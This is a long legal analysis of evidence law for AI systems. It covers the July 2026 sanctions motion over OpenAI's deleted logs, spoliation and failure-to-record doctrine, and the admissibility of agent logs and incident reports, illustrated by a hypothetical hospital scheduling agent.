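For more than four months, a court had suspended the deletion settings of hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A developer can't guarantee that it will delete users' chats after 30 days, because a judge may order it to keep them.

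### The July 2026 sanctions motion

In the winter of 2025–26, the publishers first asked Wang to sanction OpenAI for lost logs. She put off a decision in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law. On July 9 the News Plaintiffs filed a much longer motion, which accuses OpenAI of deleting evidence and hiding its ability to search what remained.

The motion alleges that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of ChatGPT conversations, and compressed tens of billions more on at least 24 occasions. Deletion and compression differ under Rule 37(e) because the rule covers only information that is lost. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reported that the publishers' earlier request called the compressed logs "functionally unavailable". But OpenAI drew the 20 million sample from its compressed archive, after estimating that retrieving and preparing that many logs would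 take about twelve weeks. The compressed logs were therefore slow to retrieve and prepare but not lost, which makes the deleted ones the stronger basis for a sanction.

Some of the alleged deletions happened after the May 2025 order. The publishers say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals while the order was in force, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion puts the total at 10% of the sample, though by its own figures it is closer to 9%. The publishers also say that OpenAI considered how to comply with the order, decided it would be too hard, and took no steps. The public version blacks out the testimony behind that claim. The claim is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, which required OpenAI to keep logs it had already segregated, because OpenAI had presumably preserved at least those logs.

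The accusation about search tools concerns Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on copied text, which began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had assembled the 88 million logs for this project. The publishers say that the project gave OpenAI tools to search conversations for copied articles, and that OpenAI had also searched its API logs for the examples in the Times' complaint. Yet OpenAI had told the court in May 2025 that it couldn't search a large set of logs. If OpenAI could have searched each month's logs, it could have saved the relevant ones before deleting the rest.

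Both sides could be partly right. The Giraffe conversations are less than 1% of the tens of billions in OpenAI's archive, so a tool that works on them might need a lot of engineering before it could search the archive. But if OpenAI had such a tool, it should probably have told the judge when she was deciding how much to preserve.

The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs and to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. They also want her to tell the jury that this finding is binding, forbid OpenAI to dispute it, and order OpenAI to pay their legal costs.

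The publishers probably have their easiest case under Rule 37(b), which lets a court punish a party for disobeying an order without proof that it meant to deprive its opponent of evidence. Rule 37(b) covers only conduct that violated an order, so the publishers need Rule 37(e) for deletions before May 13, 2025. OpenAI can point out that the court had refused a wholesale preservation order in January. To get an adverse inference for those earlier deletions, the publishers must also prove that OpenAI intended to deprive them of evidence. OpenAI's innocent explanation is that it was following deletion policies it had promised users. The publishers answer that its misleading statements about search tools show its real intent.

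They also ask Wang to punish misconduct under the court's inherent power. That power is unlikely to help them with the lost logs, because the committee's official note on the 2015 amendment says that Rule 37(e) replaces it in this area. It might help with the alleged misstatements, which are a different kind of misconduct.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes* (2026). In its formal answer in August, OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", MLex reported. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its discovery practices as routine and said the publishers had mischaracterized them.

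In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI alleges that the Times secretly deleted evidence of how much Times staff used OpenAI's models. The party that sues also has a duty to preserve evidence, and its duty can begin earlier than the defendant's because it knows about the lawsuit first.

No ruling on the July motion had been reported by early December 2026. The publishers' claims therefore remain allegations, and much of the supporting evidence is not public.

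### The hospital's log on day 30

Suppose the agent cancels the heart patient's appointment on day 0, the patient has a heart attack on day 9, and the developer's system deletes the activity log on day 30.

If the developer hears nothing until a lawyer's letter arrives on day 45, it will probably face no penalty. On day 30 it had no reason to expect a lawsuit, so the inquiry ends at the first question. Once the letter arrives, the developer must preserve everything that remains, including the two-year monitoring flags, the 2% test, the draft incident report and any surviving chats.

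Now suppose the letter arrives on day 20. The developer's lawyers tell employees to save their emails, but nobody tells the engineers who run the logging system, and the system deletes the log ten days later. The developer had a duty to preserve the log and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. The hospital's calendar may show that the appointment was canceled, but perhaps not whether a clerk told the agent to cancel it. If nothing else can replace the log, the patient has a good argument that losing it caused prejudice. A judge could let the jury hear about the deletion and bar the developer from blaming a clerk, which might decide causation. But an adverse inference would be unlikely, because nobody meant to destroy the log.

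If a manager reads the letter and writes "let it expire" to the engineers about the log, the patient can ask for an adverse inference or even a default judgment. The same log is lost as in the careless version, but the manager's message shows that the loss was intentional.

The hardest case is a complaint from the hospital on day 12. If the hospital writes only that the agent is mishandling the calendar, the developer might reasonably treat the complaint as a report of a software fault. If the hospital also mentions that a patient who lost an urgent appointment has had a heart attack, a judge would probably find that the developer should have expected a lawsuit. A cautious developer would save the log either way, since copying one week of one customer's sessions takes very little effort.

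When customers hold the logs, as they do under the newer arrangements, the patient's lawyer should write to the hospital as well. Rule 37(e) applies only to parties. A developer may still be responsible if its contract gives it control of the logs. Otherwise, if the hospital isn't a party and deletes the log before anyone demands it, the patient may have no remedy under the rule against either the hospital or the developer.

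### The incentive to delete early

Rule 37(e) gives a company a strong reason to preserve records after a dispute appears and almost none before, which favors short retention periods. Suppose 100 injured patients eventually hire lawyers, and 10 of the lawyers have written to the developer within 30 days and 60 have done so within a year. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days, it would have them in 10 cases. If it keeps them for a year, it would have them in 60. The shorter period eliminates the logs in 50 more cases without any risk of sanctions.

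The missing logs hurt the patients more than the developer, because the patients have the burden of proof. Suppose the agent was at fault in 25 of the 50 cases and a hospital clerk in the other 25. With the logs, the developer would lose about 25 cases. Without them, many of the patients harmed by the agent couldn't prove that it was responsible. The developer would also lose the evidence that cleared it in the other 25 cases, but it would need that evidence less. So a developer can gain from deleting its logs early even if it expects them to be favorable about half the time.

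*Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) was a criminal case about an accounting firm that shredded documents. The Supreme Court recognized that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information away from others, and that following a valid policy is ordinarily lawful. But a policy isn't a defense once a company expects a lawsuit. The chip designer Rambus adopted a retention policy in 1998 while planning patent suits against memory makers, and held "shred days" to carry it out. In 2011 an appeals court upheld a finding of spoliation because Rambus already expected to sue by the second shred day.

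An earlier case, *Lewy v. Remington Arms* (1988), suggests that a court can also ask whether a retention period was reasonable for the type of record. The appeals court thought that three years might be fine for appointment books but too short for customers' complaints about a rifle that could fire unexpectedly. By that reasoning, 30 days might be reasonable for ordinary chatbot conversations but too short for records of an agent that handles urgent medical care. Since 2015, though, a plaintiff who wants an adverse inference over lost electronic records has also had to prove intent, and a developer can usually give privacy as its reason for a short period, often truthfully.

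Deleting records quickly also helps a developer less if its product keeps injuring people. After the first heart patient sues, the developer must preserve records relevant to that case, which may include later cancellations by the same version of the agent. A second patient could then benefit from a log that the developer kept because of the first patient's lawsuit.

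## Records that were never made

Suppose the developer of the hospital's scheduling agent had never logged any sessions. The hospital's calendar shows that the heart patient's appointment disappeared one afternoon. The patient blames the agent, but the developer says a clerk told the agent to clear the week. Rule 37(e) doesn't help the patient, because it covers only electronic records that a party had and then lost.

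### Failing to record is rarely spoliation

US judges have repeatedly refused to treat a recording that nobody made as destroyed evidence. In *Walkie Check Productions v. ViacomCBS* (2023), a production company claimed that the television network BET had copied its idea for a show called *House Party*. BET streamed about 90 episodes live on Instagram and Facebook, which didn't record them automatically, and the defendants could produce only 39. The company argued that the defendants should at least have recorded the episodes streamed after July 2020, when they learned that it planned to sue. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, Judge Katherine Polk Failla answered that "a failure to create records" is not spoliation, because a party can preserve only what already exists. She distinguished an earlier case in which a locomotive's event recorder saved data automatically.

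*Getty Properties v. Raceway Petroleum* (2005) concerned a gasoline leak. A monitor on the station's fuel tanks could print a history of its alarms, but Raceway had no printouts from the years of the leak. *Failure to Create Data Distinguished from Spoliation and Not Subject to Sanction* explains that the court refused an adverse inference because Raceway had failed to create data rather than deleted it. The monitor had presumably registered the alarms in some form, so not making a record was already hard to distinguish from letting one lapse. In *Malletier v. Dooney & Bourke* (2006), a handbag company had not saved conversations from its customer chat room, and for most of the period its software had no ready way to do so. K&L Gates' *Court Rejects Spoliation Claim* (2007) quotes the judge comparing the request for sanctions to a demand that a company record its incoming phone calls.

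There are practical reasons for the distinction. Companies don't record most of what happens in their offices, and a duty to record whatever might matter in a lawsuit would have no obvious limit. The usual reason for an adverse inference also doesn't apply, because a developer that never turned on logging can't have known what the log of one appointment would show.

Oddly, a developer that logs every session and carelessly lets one log expire after a lawyer's letter can face penalties, while a competitor that logs nothing probably can't. A developer that switched off its logging when the letter arrived would be at greater risk, since a judge could conclude that it was deliberately trying to deprive the patient of evidence. But it isn't clear that Rule 37(e) would cover logs the system never wrote.

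### TorrentSpy's server memory

*Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007) is the best-known case in which a court made a company start recording. Film studios sued the owners of TorrentSpy, a search engine for files that helped people download films from each other's computers. The studios wanted to show which files TorrentSpy's users had requested. The server software could log these requests, but the owners had promised users not to track them and, according to the legal research site LLRX, had deliberately switched logging off. Each request was therefore held only in the server's random access memory (RAM), a computer's short-term memory, and disappeared within six hours.

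In May 2007 Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian ordered the owners to save the requests from then on and produce them, with users' internet addresses masked. The owners objected in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that they would be creating the logs only because the court had compelled them to. Chooljian reasoned that the data already existed in memory, so saving it did not create a new document. The law firm Duane Morris points out that the owners could comply by turning on the logging feature.

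In August, the district judge upheld the order in *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell* (Cooper, 2007), rejecting the argument that data counts as "stored" only if it is kept for later retrieval. Rule 34 covers data stored in any medium from which a party can obtain it, and the owners could copy these requests out of memory. Cooper also relied on an appeals court decision that software in RAM is permanent enough to infringe copyright. A month before the magistrate's hearing, the owners had begun sending users' requests through an outside company, but this didn't help them because they could route the requests back to their own servers at any time.

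Neither judge punished the owners for failing to save requests before the order. Chooljian declined to do so because no court had previously held that Rule 34 covered data in RAM, according to e-Discovery Team's *Most Popular Post of All Time (Summer Rerun)* (2009). The owners lost the case that December when Cooper entered a default against them for destroying other evidence, including posts on TorrentSpy's forums.

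Critics feared that every company would have to save the contents of its computers' memory. Chooljian had tried to prevent that reading of her ruling in a footnote, which Proskauer's *Discovery Ruling Raises Significant Privacy and eDiscovery Concerns* (2007) quotes. She gave three reasons particular to the case: the requests might decide it, the studios couldn't get them any other way, and the owners had no credible evidence that saving them would be a serious burden. Courts have rarely gone further. In 2025 a machinery company asked a federal court in Delaware to make its opponent retain, in "real time", all the data in RAM whenever certain software ran. IP/DE (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Sherry Fallon found the request too broad and vague and told the parties to negotiate.

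### An AI agent's intermediate steps

Before the scheduling agent cancels an appointment, it reads the calendar, may write out some reasoning, and sends a command to the calendar software. This text stays in a computer's memory while the agent works, because the model needs it to choose the next step. Under Cooper's reasoning, the text is stored information even if the developer never saves it. A judge could order the developer to save it, and a request for such an order would be strongest if it covered a single hospital and the developer only had to change a setting. A promise of zero data retention wouldn't necessarily prevent the order, since TorrentSpy's promise to its users didn't prevent one.

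The model's internal calculations also pass through memory, in enormous quantities and for a tiny fraction of a second. Few experts could interpret them, so a demand for all of them would resemble the Delaware request more than the TorrentSpy one. An explanation that the agent never wrote, however, was never in memory, so nobody can preserve it.

An order like this would come too late for the heart patient, whose session ended before anyone thought of suing. It would be more useful to patients who want to show that the agent is still canceling urgent visits. Their lawyers would have to ask the judge early, as the studios did. The production company in *Walkie Check* waited and asked for a penalty, and Failla would not punish BET for failing to save its livestreams, which also existed only briefly. Both decisions come from trial courts, so another judge could disagree with either.

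### Wage records and surgical notes

Some legal rules put a party at a disadvantage for lacking a record, even if nobody destroyed one. The oldest important US example is *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946). Workers at a Michigan pottery claimed that the company hadn't paid them for time spent walking to their benches and preparing to work. Federal law required employers to keep records of working hours, but the company's time cards didn't show how long these tasks took. The Supreme Court wrote that denying the workers any recovery for lack of precise proof would "place a premium" on bad record keeping.

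This rule applies when an employer has failed to keep the hours records that the law requires. The workers must first prove that they did some unpaid work and give enough evidence to reasonably estimate how much. The employer then has to prove the exact amount or show that the estimate is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award damages based on the estimate. Congress soon overrode the Court's ruling on walking time, but courts still shift the burden. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let slaughterhouse workers fill a gap in their employer's records with an expert's estimates from 744 videotaped observations.

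*Mt. Clemens* would do little for a single heart patient, because it relaxes the proof required for the amount of harm but not for whether the defendant caused any. It would help more in a suit on behalf of many patients. If a statute had required the developer to log cancellations, the patients could use the 2% rate from the test to estimate how many were wrongful. At 10,000 runs a month, that would be about 200 a month, assuming the test resembled real use. The developer would then have to accept that estimate or produce a better one.

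The Florida Supreme Court went further in *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987). A woman became pregnant outside the womb after a sterilization operation and was seriously injured when the pregnancy ruptured. The surgeon's notes were missing. The court held that if a patient first satisfies the judge that missing records hinder her ability to prove negligence, the jury must presume that the surgeon was negligent unless the hospital proves otherwise. Because Florida hospitals had a duty to make these notes as well as keep them, the presumption can apply to notes that a surgeon never wrote. The court rejected a harsher rule that would have made a hospital lose automatically if it had deliberately omitted or removed the notes.

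If a state extended *Valcin* to AI developers, the heart patient would have to show that the developer had a duty to log the session and that the missing log made negligence too hard to prove. The developer would then have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. But the presumption in *Valcin* concerns negligence, and the dispute over the clerk is about causation, so a court would have to extend the presumption again before the developer had to prove that the clerk was responsible.

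The patient might do better against the hospital, which already has a legal duty to keep medical records, though a judge might not consider a calendar change a medical record. If a federal court heard the case, Federal Rule of Evidence 302 would require it to apply state law on the effect of such a presumption.

### Liability for leaving a case without evidence

Porat and Stein (1999), in *Liability Under Uncertainty*, propose replacing these scattered devices with a general rule that anyone who negligently makes a civil case harder to decide by leaving it short of evidence is liable. They call this harm "evidential damage" and argue that people can inflict it without touching a document, because evidence consists of the inferences a court can draw. Under this rule, a developer that carelessly failed to log its agent's actions could be liable even if it destroyed nothing.

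The patient would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have logged the session and that the missing log weakened the patient's case. Porat and Stein then offer two remedies. The first is to shift the burden of proof, so that the developer loses if the jury can't tell whether the agent or the clerk was responsible. The second is to make the developer compensate the patient for the drop in the case's settlement value. Suppose the patient would have had a 50% chance of winning $1 million with a log but has a 20% chance without one. The expected value of the case has fallen from $500,000 to $200,000, so the developer would owe $300,000. Someone outside the lawsuit can also owe compensation, so the developer could have to pay for the missing log even if the patient sued only the hospital.

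They would not require records that cost more than the damage they prevent. As a rough estimate for the hospital example, 10,000 runs a month would injure between two and three patients a year at the failure and injury rates used earlier for the Learned Hand formula. If they all sued, the missing logs would cost the patients about $720,000 a year, at $300,000 each. Storing 120,000 text logs should cost far less, although this comparison leaves out the risk to patients' privacy, which is much harder to estimate in dollars.

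Courts have adopted this idea only in part. Porat and Stein cite *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence* (1994), in which Alaska's highest court shifted the burden of proof in a malpractice case because the defendants had negligently breached a duty to keep records. Some states let people sue separately over lost evidence. Most of these states allow such claims only when someone outside the original lawsuit lost the evidence, according to USLAW Network's *Spoliation of Evidence Compendium of Law*, and they generally require that the outsider had a duty to preserve it. Such a claim would usually fail against a developer that never made a log.

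### Obvious malfunctions and undisclosed harm

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule instead depends on the model's behavior, whether or not a record is missing. A court could count behavior as a malfunction if it would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or if it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or other people. An agent that cancels an urgent cardiology visit to tidy a calendar fits the second description fairly well.

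In the milder version, proof of the malfunction is enough to send the patient's case to a jury, which may find the developer negligent but doesn't have to. In the stronger one, the jury must find for the patient unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care. Under either version, the patient wouldn't need an expert witness on the developer's safety practices. Finding one could be difficult because many qualified people have financial or social ties to the large developers.

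The patient would still have to prove that the agent malfunctioned, which the missing log leaves uncertain. If the calendar shows that the agent's account made the change, that may be enough to establish what the agent did, but not whether a clerk had told it to clear the week. The rule is therefore most useful when the malfunction leaves a trace outside the developer's systems, such as a chat on the user's phone.

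A patient who can win by proving only the malfunction also has less reason to search the developer's tests and emails, and in other industries such searches have helped expose dangerous products. Ramakrishnan accepts some loss of information because it seems unfair to make an injured person with a good case pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Plaintiffs would still have a reason to look for evidence of fault, since they need it to win punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish egregious conduct.

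Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures make a developer that loses an injury suit pay extra damages, to the plaintiff or the government, if it had not discovered the incident and disclosed it to the public or the government. A milder version would penalize only developers that hadn't taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. The hospital's developer, which never finished its incident report, would probably owe extra damages under the stricter version, but under the milder one it could argue that what it did after the complaint was reasonable.

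Extra damages are available only to a patient who wins the original suit, so they don't help someone who loses for lack of a log. They can still remove the developer's gain from having no logs. If the agent seriously injures 25 patients and only 10 can prove it, damages of $1 million each cost the developer $10 million instead of $25 million. Adding $1.5 million to each award would make up the difference. But courts would have to guess how many injuries went unproved, and Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully overcome developers' reasons not to investigate.

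### What a careful developer would have recorded

A judge who penalizes a missing record must first decide that a careful developer would have made it. Lawmakers have largely settled that question for wages and surgical notes, but AI developers have had much less guidance. Hindsight makes the problem worse. After a heart attack, a test with a full calendar looks like an obvious precaution, but the developer could have run thousands of other tests, and nobody can say in general which ones it should have chosen. Developers that feared penalties for every gap might record far more than they needed, including private conversations.

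Porat and Stein would answer that courts already decide what reasonable care requires, and can weigh the cost of a record like that of any other precaution. This works fairly well for activity logs, because software can write them automatically, many developers already keep them, and Ezell and colleagues have described what they should contain. It works less well for tests, and badly for internal messages, because a court would have to decide what an employee should have thought worth writing down.

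The debate over police body cameras offers a model for a limited duty to record. ACLU of Massachusetts' *No Tape, No Testimony* (2016) proposes a jury instruction for cases in which an officer failed to record an encounter or lost the recording. The instruction rests on the principle that police should record investigative encounters when reasonable. A similar rule for AI could cover agents that take consequential actions, such as changing medical appointments, but not ordinary chatbot conversations. The developer could still explain a gap, for instance by showing that a hospital had insisted on zero retention.

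Even a limited rule would be hard to apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. The developer doesn't receive the sessions people run this way, so it can't log them. To blame the developer for the missing record, a court would have to find that releasing the weights was careless.

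## When logs and incident reports are admissible at trial

The jury may never see a document that the patient's lawyers obtained in discovery. The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what a federal jury may consider, even when state law governs the claim, and most states have similar rules. Under these rules, the patient can use almost anything the developer's staff wrote, while the developer often struggles to use its own records. We assume that the activity log of the canceled appointment has survived.

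### Hearsay needs a person

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. If an engineer wrote in a chat that a clerk had told the agent to clear the week, the developer can't simply show the jury that message to prove the clerk gave the instruction. It must call a witness who knows what happened or find an exception to the rule.

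Under Rule 801, only a person can make a "statement", so a record that software produces by itself is usually not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said he was still in Mexico when agents arrested him near the border. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. If someone had placed and labeled the marker by hand, it would have been hearsay.

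Most of the agent's log resembles the automatic marker because software wrote it, including the timestamps, the commands to the calendar and the calendar's replies. People wrote the prompts, but a prompt isn't always hearsay. The developer would offer the instruction "Clear the week" only to show that the clerk gave it, so it isn't hearsay. The assertion "This visit isn't urgent" would be hearsay if the developer used it to prove that the visit wasn't urgent, but not to explain why the agent canceled it.

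The agent's written-out reasoning isn't hearsay under the current definition either, even if it reads like a person's explanation. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

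In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes redefining hearsay to include AI statements and using the existing exceptions to decide which ones a jury may hear. If the agent wrote that a cardiology visit was routine, neither side could use those words to prove that it was routine unless an exception applied. A regularly kept log might well qualify for one.

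### The business-records exception

Other parts of the developer's files plainly contain people's statements, such as a reviewer's note on a monitoring flag. Rule 803(6) lets a party use a business record despite the hearsay rule. The drafters, whom *§ 33.10 BUSINESS RECORDS* quotes, thought such records reliable because businesses check them systematically, depend on them and give employees a duty to be accurate. The exception has five conditions:

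1. Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. A reviewer who reads a flagged session and writes a note that day qualifies. An engineer who reconstructs the week from memory two months later probably doesn't.
2. The organization kept the record in the course of a regular activity, such as reviewing flags or fixing faults.
3. Making that kind of record was a regular practice. An incident report qualifies more easily if the developer writes one after every serious failure than if this was its first.
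4. A qualified witness shows that the record meets the first three conditions, either in court or in a written certification. The witness need not have written the record but must understand how the company makes such records.
5. The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way someone prepared the record, makes it untrustworthy.

The exception covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events, so an engineer's view of why the agent failed can qualify. A technical opinion may also have to meet the rules on expert evidence. The exception doesn't automatically cover what outsiders told the engineer. If the incident report repeats a hospital manager's account of what the clerk did, the developer needs separate grounds for using that account, because the manager had no duty to the developer to report accurately.

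Chats and emails often fail the third condition. In *United States v. Cone* (2013), an appeals court rejected the idea that emails are business records merely because a business regularly sends and keeps them.

### The plaintiff's advantage

The patient can avoid most of these conditions. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. A company's own statements include what its employees said or wrote about matters within their jobs while they worked there. Teaching notes from Indiana University give the example of a landlord's record of damage to an apartment. The tenant can use it against the landlord as an opponent's statement, but the landlord can use it against the tenant only by proving that it is a business record.

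An employee's statement can be admitted against the employer even if the employee didn't see what happened. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), a small boy was injured in a yard where an employee of the center kept a wolf named Sophie. The employee, who hadn't witnessed the incident, left the center's president a note saying that Sophie had bitten a child. The appeals court held that the jury should have seen the note in the case against the center. An engineer's message that "the agent dropped another urgent visit" could likewise reach the jury even if the engineer was guessing.

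The table applies the hearsay rules to the hospital developer's records.

| Record | If the patient offers it | If the developer offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Automatic entries are not hearsay | Automatic entries are not hearsay |
| Monitoring flag | The score is not hearsay, and a reviewer's note is an opponent's statement | The score is not hearsay, but the note must be a business record |
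| 2% test | Raw results are not hearsay, and the written summary is an opponent's statement | Raw results are not hearsay, but the summary must be a business record |
| Draft incident report | An opponent's statement, even unfinished | Needs an exception, and a draft that nobody relied on is a weak business record |
| Staff chats | An opponent's statement if they concern the author's job | Usually excluded as proof of what they assert |

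A judge can still exclude any of these records if they are irrelevant or privileged, or if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs their value as evidence. A record from outside the company, such as an independent evaluator's test report, is not the developer's statement unless the developer authorized or adopted it.

The developer can reduce the imbalance in some ways. The engineer can testify in person and face cross-examination. If the patient's lawyers read the jury one damaging sentence from the draft report, Rule 106 lets the developer add any other parts that the jury should, in fairness, consider with it, even if they are hearsay.

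A recent amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) also helps when witnesses change their accounts. Suppose the clerk told a colleague, "I told the agent to clear the week," but denies it at trial. Previously, the developer could have used the remark only to make the jury doubt the clerk's testimony, because the clerk hadn't made it under oath. The amendment makes any testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statements admissible (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025), so the developer could now use the remark to prove that the clerk gave the instruction. The Supreme Court (2026) ordered the amendment to take effect on December 1, 2026, and to govern pending cases where that is just and practicable.

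### The train driver's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman*

*Palmer v. Hoffman* (Douglas, 1943) describes a collision between a train and a car at a crossing in Massachusetts on the night of December 25, 1940. Two days later, a railroad manager and a state official interviewed the train's driver, who signed a statement. The driver died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record.

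In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the Supreme Court refused to admit a railroad's accident statement because it was not "made for the systematic conduct of the business as a business". A railroad needs payrolls and bills to operate, but the main use of an accident statement was "in litigating, not in railroading". The railroad took such statements regularly, but Justice Douglas reasoned that if regularity were enough, any company could get its own version of an accident before a jury by adopting a routine for writing it down.

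Courts have since read the decision more narrowly, as a warning about the writer's motive. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), an appeals court admitted a railroad's reports about a brakeman's injury. The employees who wrote them had not been involved in the accident and so had no reason to protect themselves. Accident reports can therefore be admitted as business records, but a judge will ask who wrote them and why.

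In the hospital case, the developer has a reasonable argument for admitting the report if an engineer started it the day after the hospital's complaint, followed the company's usual procedure, and used it to fix the agent. The argument is weaker if the engineer had built the scheduling feature and could be blamed, and weaker still if the engineer started the report only after a lawyer's letter arrived. A report that the company's lawyers commissioned for the lawsuit may be work product, which would largely protect it from discovery, but the developer would then struggle to use the favorable parts at trial.

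None of this restricts the patient, because *Palmer* concerns a company's use of its own report. The company can make little use of a self-serving report it wrote, and a candid one is admissible against it.

### Proving that a log is genuine

Under Rule 901, a party that offers a log needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. For computer records, Rule 901(b)(9) allows the party to do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. For example, an engineer could explain that the software writes an entry each time the agent sends a command, and that tests have found the entries to match the commands.

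Since 2017, the engineer usually hasn't had to testify to this in court. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify in writing how an electronic system generated a record. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certification that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the log would almost certainly produce a different hash, so matching hashes show that the copy is exact. The other side must receive notice of either certificate and a chance to challenge it.

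A matching hash doesn't prove that the original was correct. If the logging software attached the clerk's instruction to the wrong session, an exact copy would contain the same mistake. According to Furman's report, certification under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but not reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between the two because it calls for proof of an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the *Texas Law Review*'s site, discusses a memo in which the committee's reporter, the professor who prepares its drafts, warned that repealing the rule could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

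Text logs are also easy to fake. A draft Rule 901(c) would require a party that says generative AI fabricated an item to present some evidence of the fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was probably authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter suggested several grounds for suspicion, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who had held it. A developer could expect an opponent to raise these grounds against a log that its staff had exported by hand into a spreadsheet.

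### When an entry is missing

Rule 803(7) also allows a party to use the absence of a log entry as evidence that an event did not occur, provided the organization regularly recorded events of that kind. The rule lets the opponent defeat this by showing "a lack of trustworthiness".

Suppose the log lists every message sent to the agent that week, and none came from a clerk. The patient can argue that no clerk told the agent to clear the calendar. If the log instead contains no command to cancel the cardiology visit, the developer can argue that a person canceled it by hand. A purely automatic log may not need a hearsay exception for either argument, but a judge or jury would still be concerned about whether the log would have recorded the event if it had happened.

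How much a missing log entry proves depends on how complete the log is. If the developer saved only one session in ten to reduce costs, a missing entry would prove very little. A lack of monitoring flags would also be weak evidence that the agent was working properly, since most monitoring doesn't look for scheduling mistakes. A developer that deleted the whole log after 30 days can't use the gap as evidence that nothing went wrong.

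### Repairs and the investigations behind them

After the heart attack, the developer changes the agent so that a nurse must approve every urgent cancellation. Rule 407 prevents the patient from using the change to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Lawmakers didn't want companies to delay repairs because juries might treat them as admissions of fault. A repair also doesn't necessarily show fault, since a careful company may make one after an accident it didn't cause.

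The patient can mention the repair for other purposes. If the developer claims that approval by a nurse was never feasible, the patient can answer that the developer introduced it a month later. The patient can also use the repair to contradict a witness who says nobody could have made the agent safer.

The rule protects measures that a company takes after an injury, so it wouldn't cover a repair made before the agent canceled this patient's visit. A repair on day 5, after the cancellation but before the heart attack, is harder to classify because the rule's text refers to an earlier injury, while the committee's 1997 note refers to the occurrence that produced the damage.

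Many courts don't extend the protection for repairs to the investigation that led to them. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), an appeals court allowed evidence of tests that a manufacturer had run after a crash. It reasoned that a test only reveals a problem and that the remedy is what the company does about it. In 1989, the federal appeals court for California and other western states took a similar view of a report on an air crash. But three years earlier, in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles*, the same court had treated a police department's internal investigation as part of the remedy and kept it from the jury.

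For the hospital's developer, the new approval step would therefore be protected, but the engineer's account of the causes probably wouldn't be. It's less clear whether a paragraph on what should change would be protected, because it comes close to describing the repair. A judge could admit the findings and black out the recommendations. The developer would get the clearest protection by fixing the agent without recording what was wrong with it, but other engineers need that record to learn from the failure.

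### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule clearly applies to an expert who relies on an AI system, but less clearly to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), it would have held machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same standards as expert testimony.

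The proposed rule received two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the term would literally include a computer printout. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move the rule forward.

It did prepare a new draft, which Furman's report includes. The draft covers only the products of artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's note, judges should consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A developer that wanted to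 use its AI's conclusions in court would therefore have a reason to keep detailed records of how the AI reached them.

The draft is not close to becoming law. In September 2026 the parent committee, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), listed it as still under consideration. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

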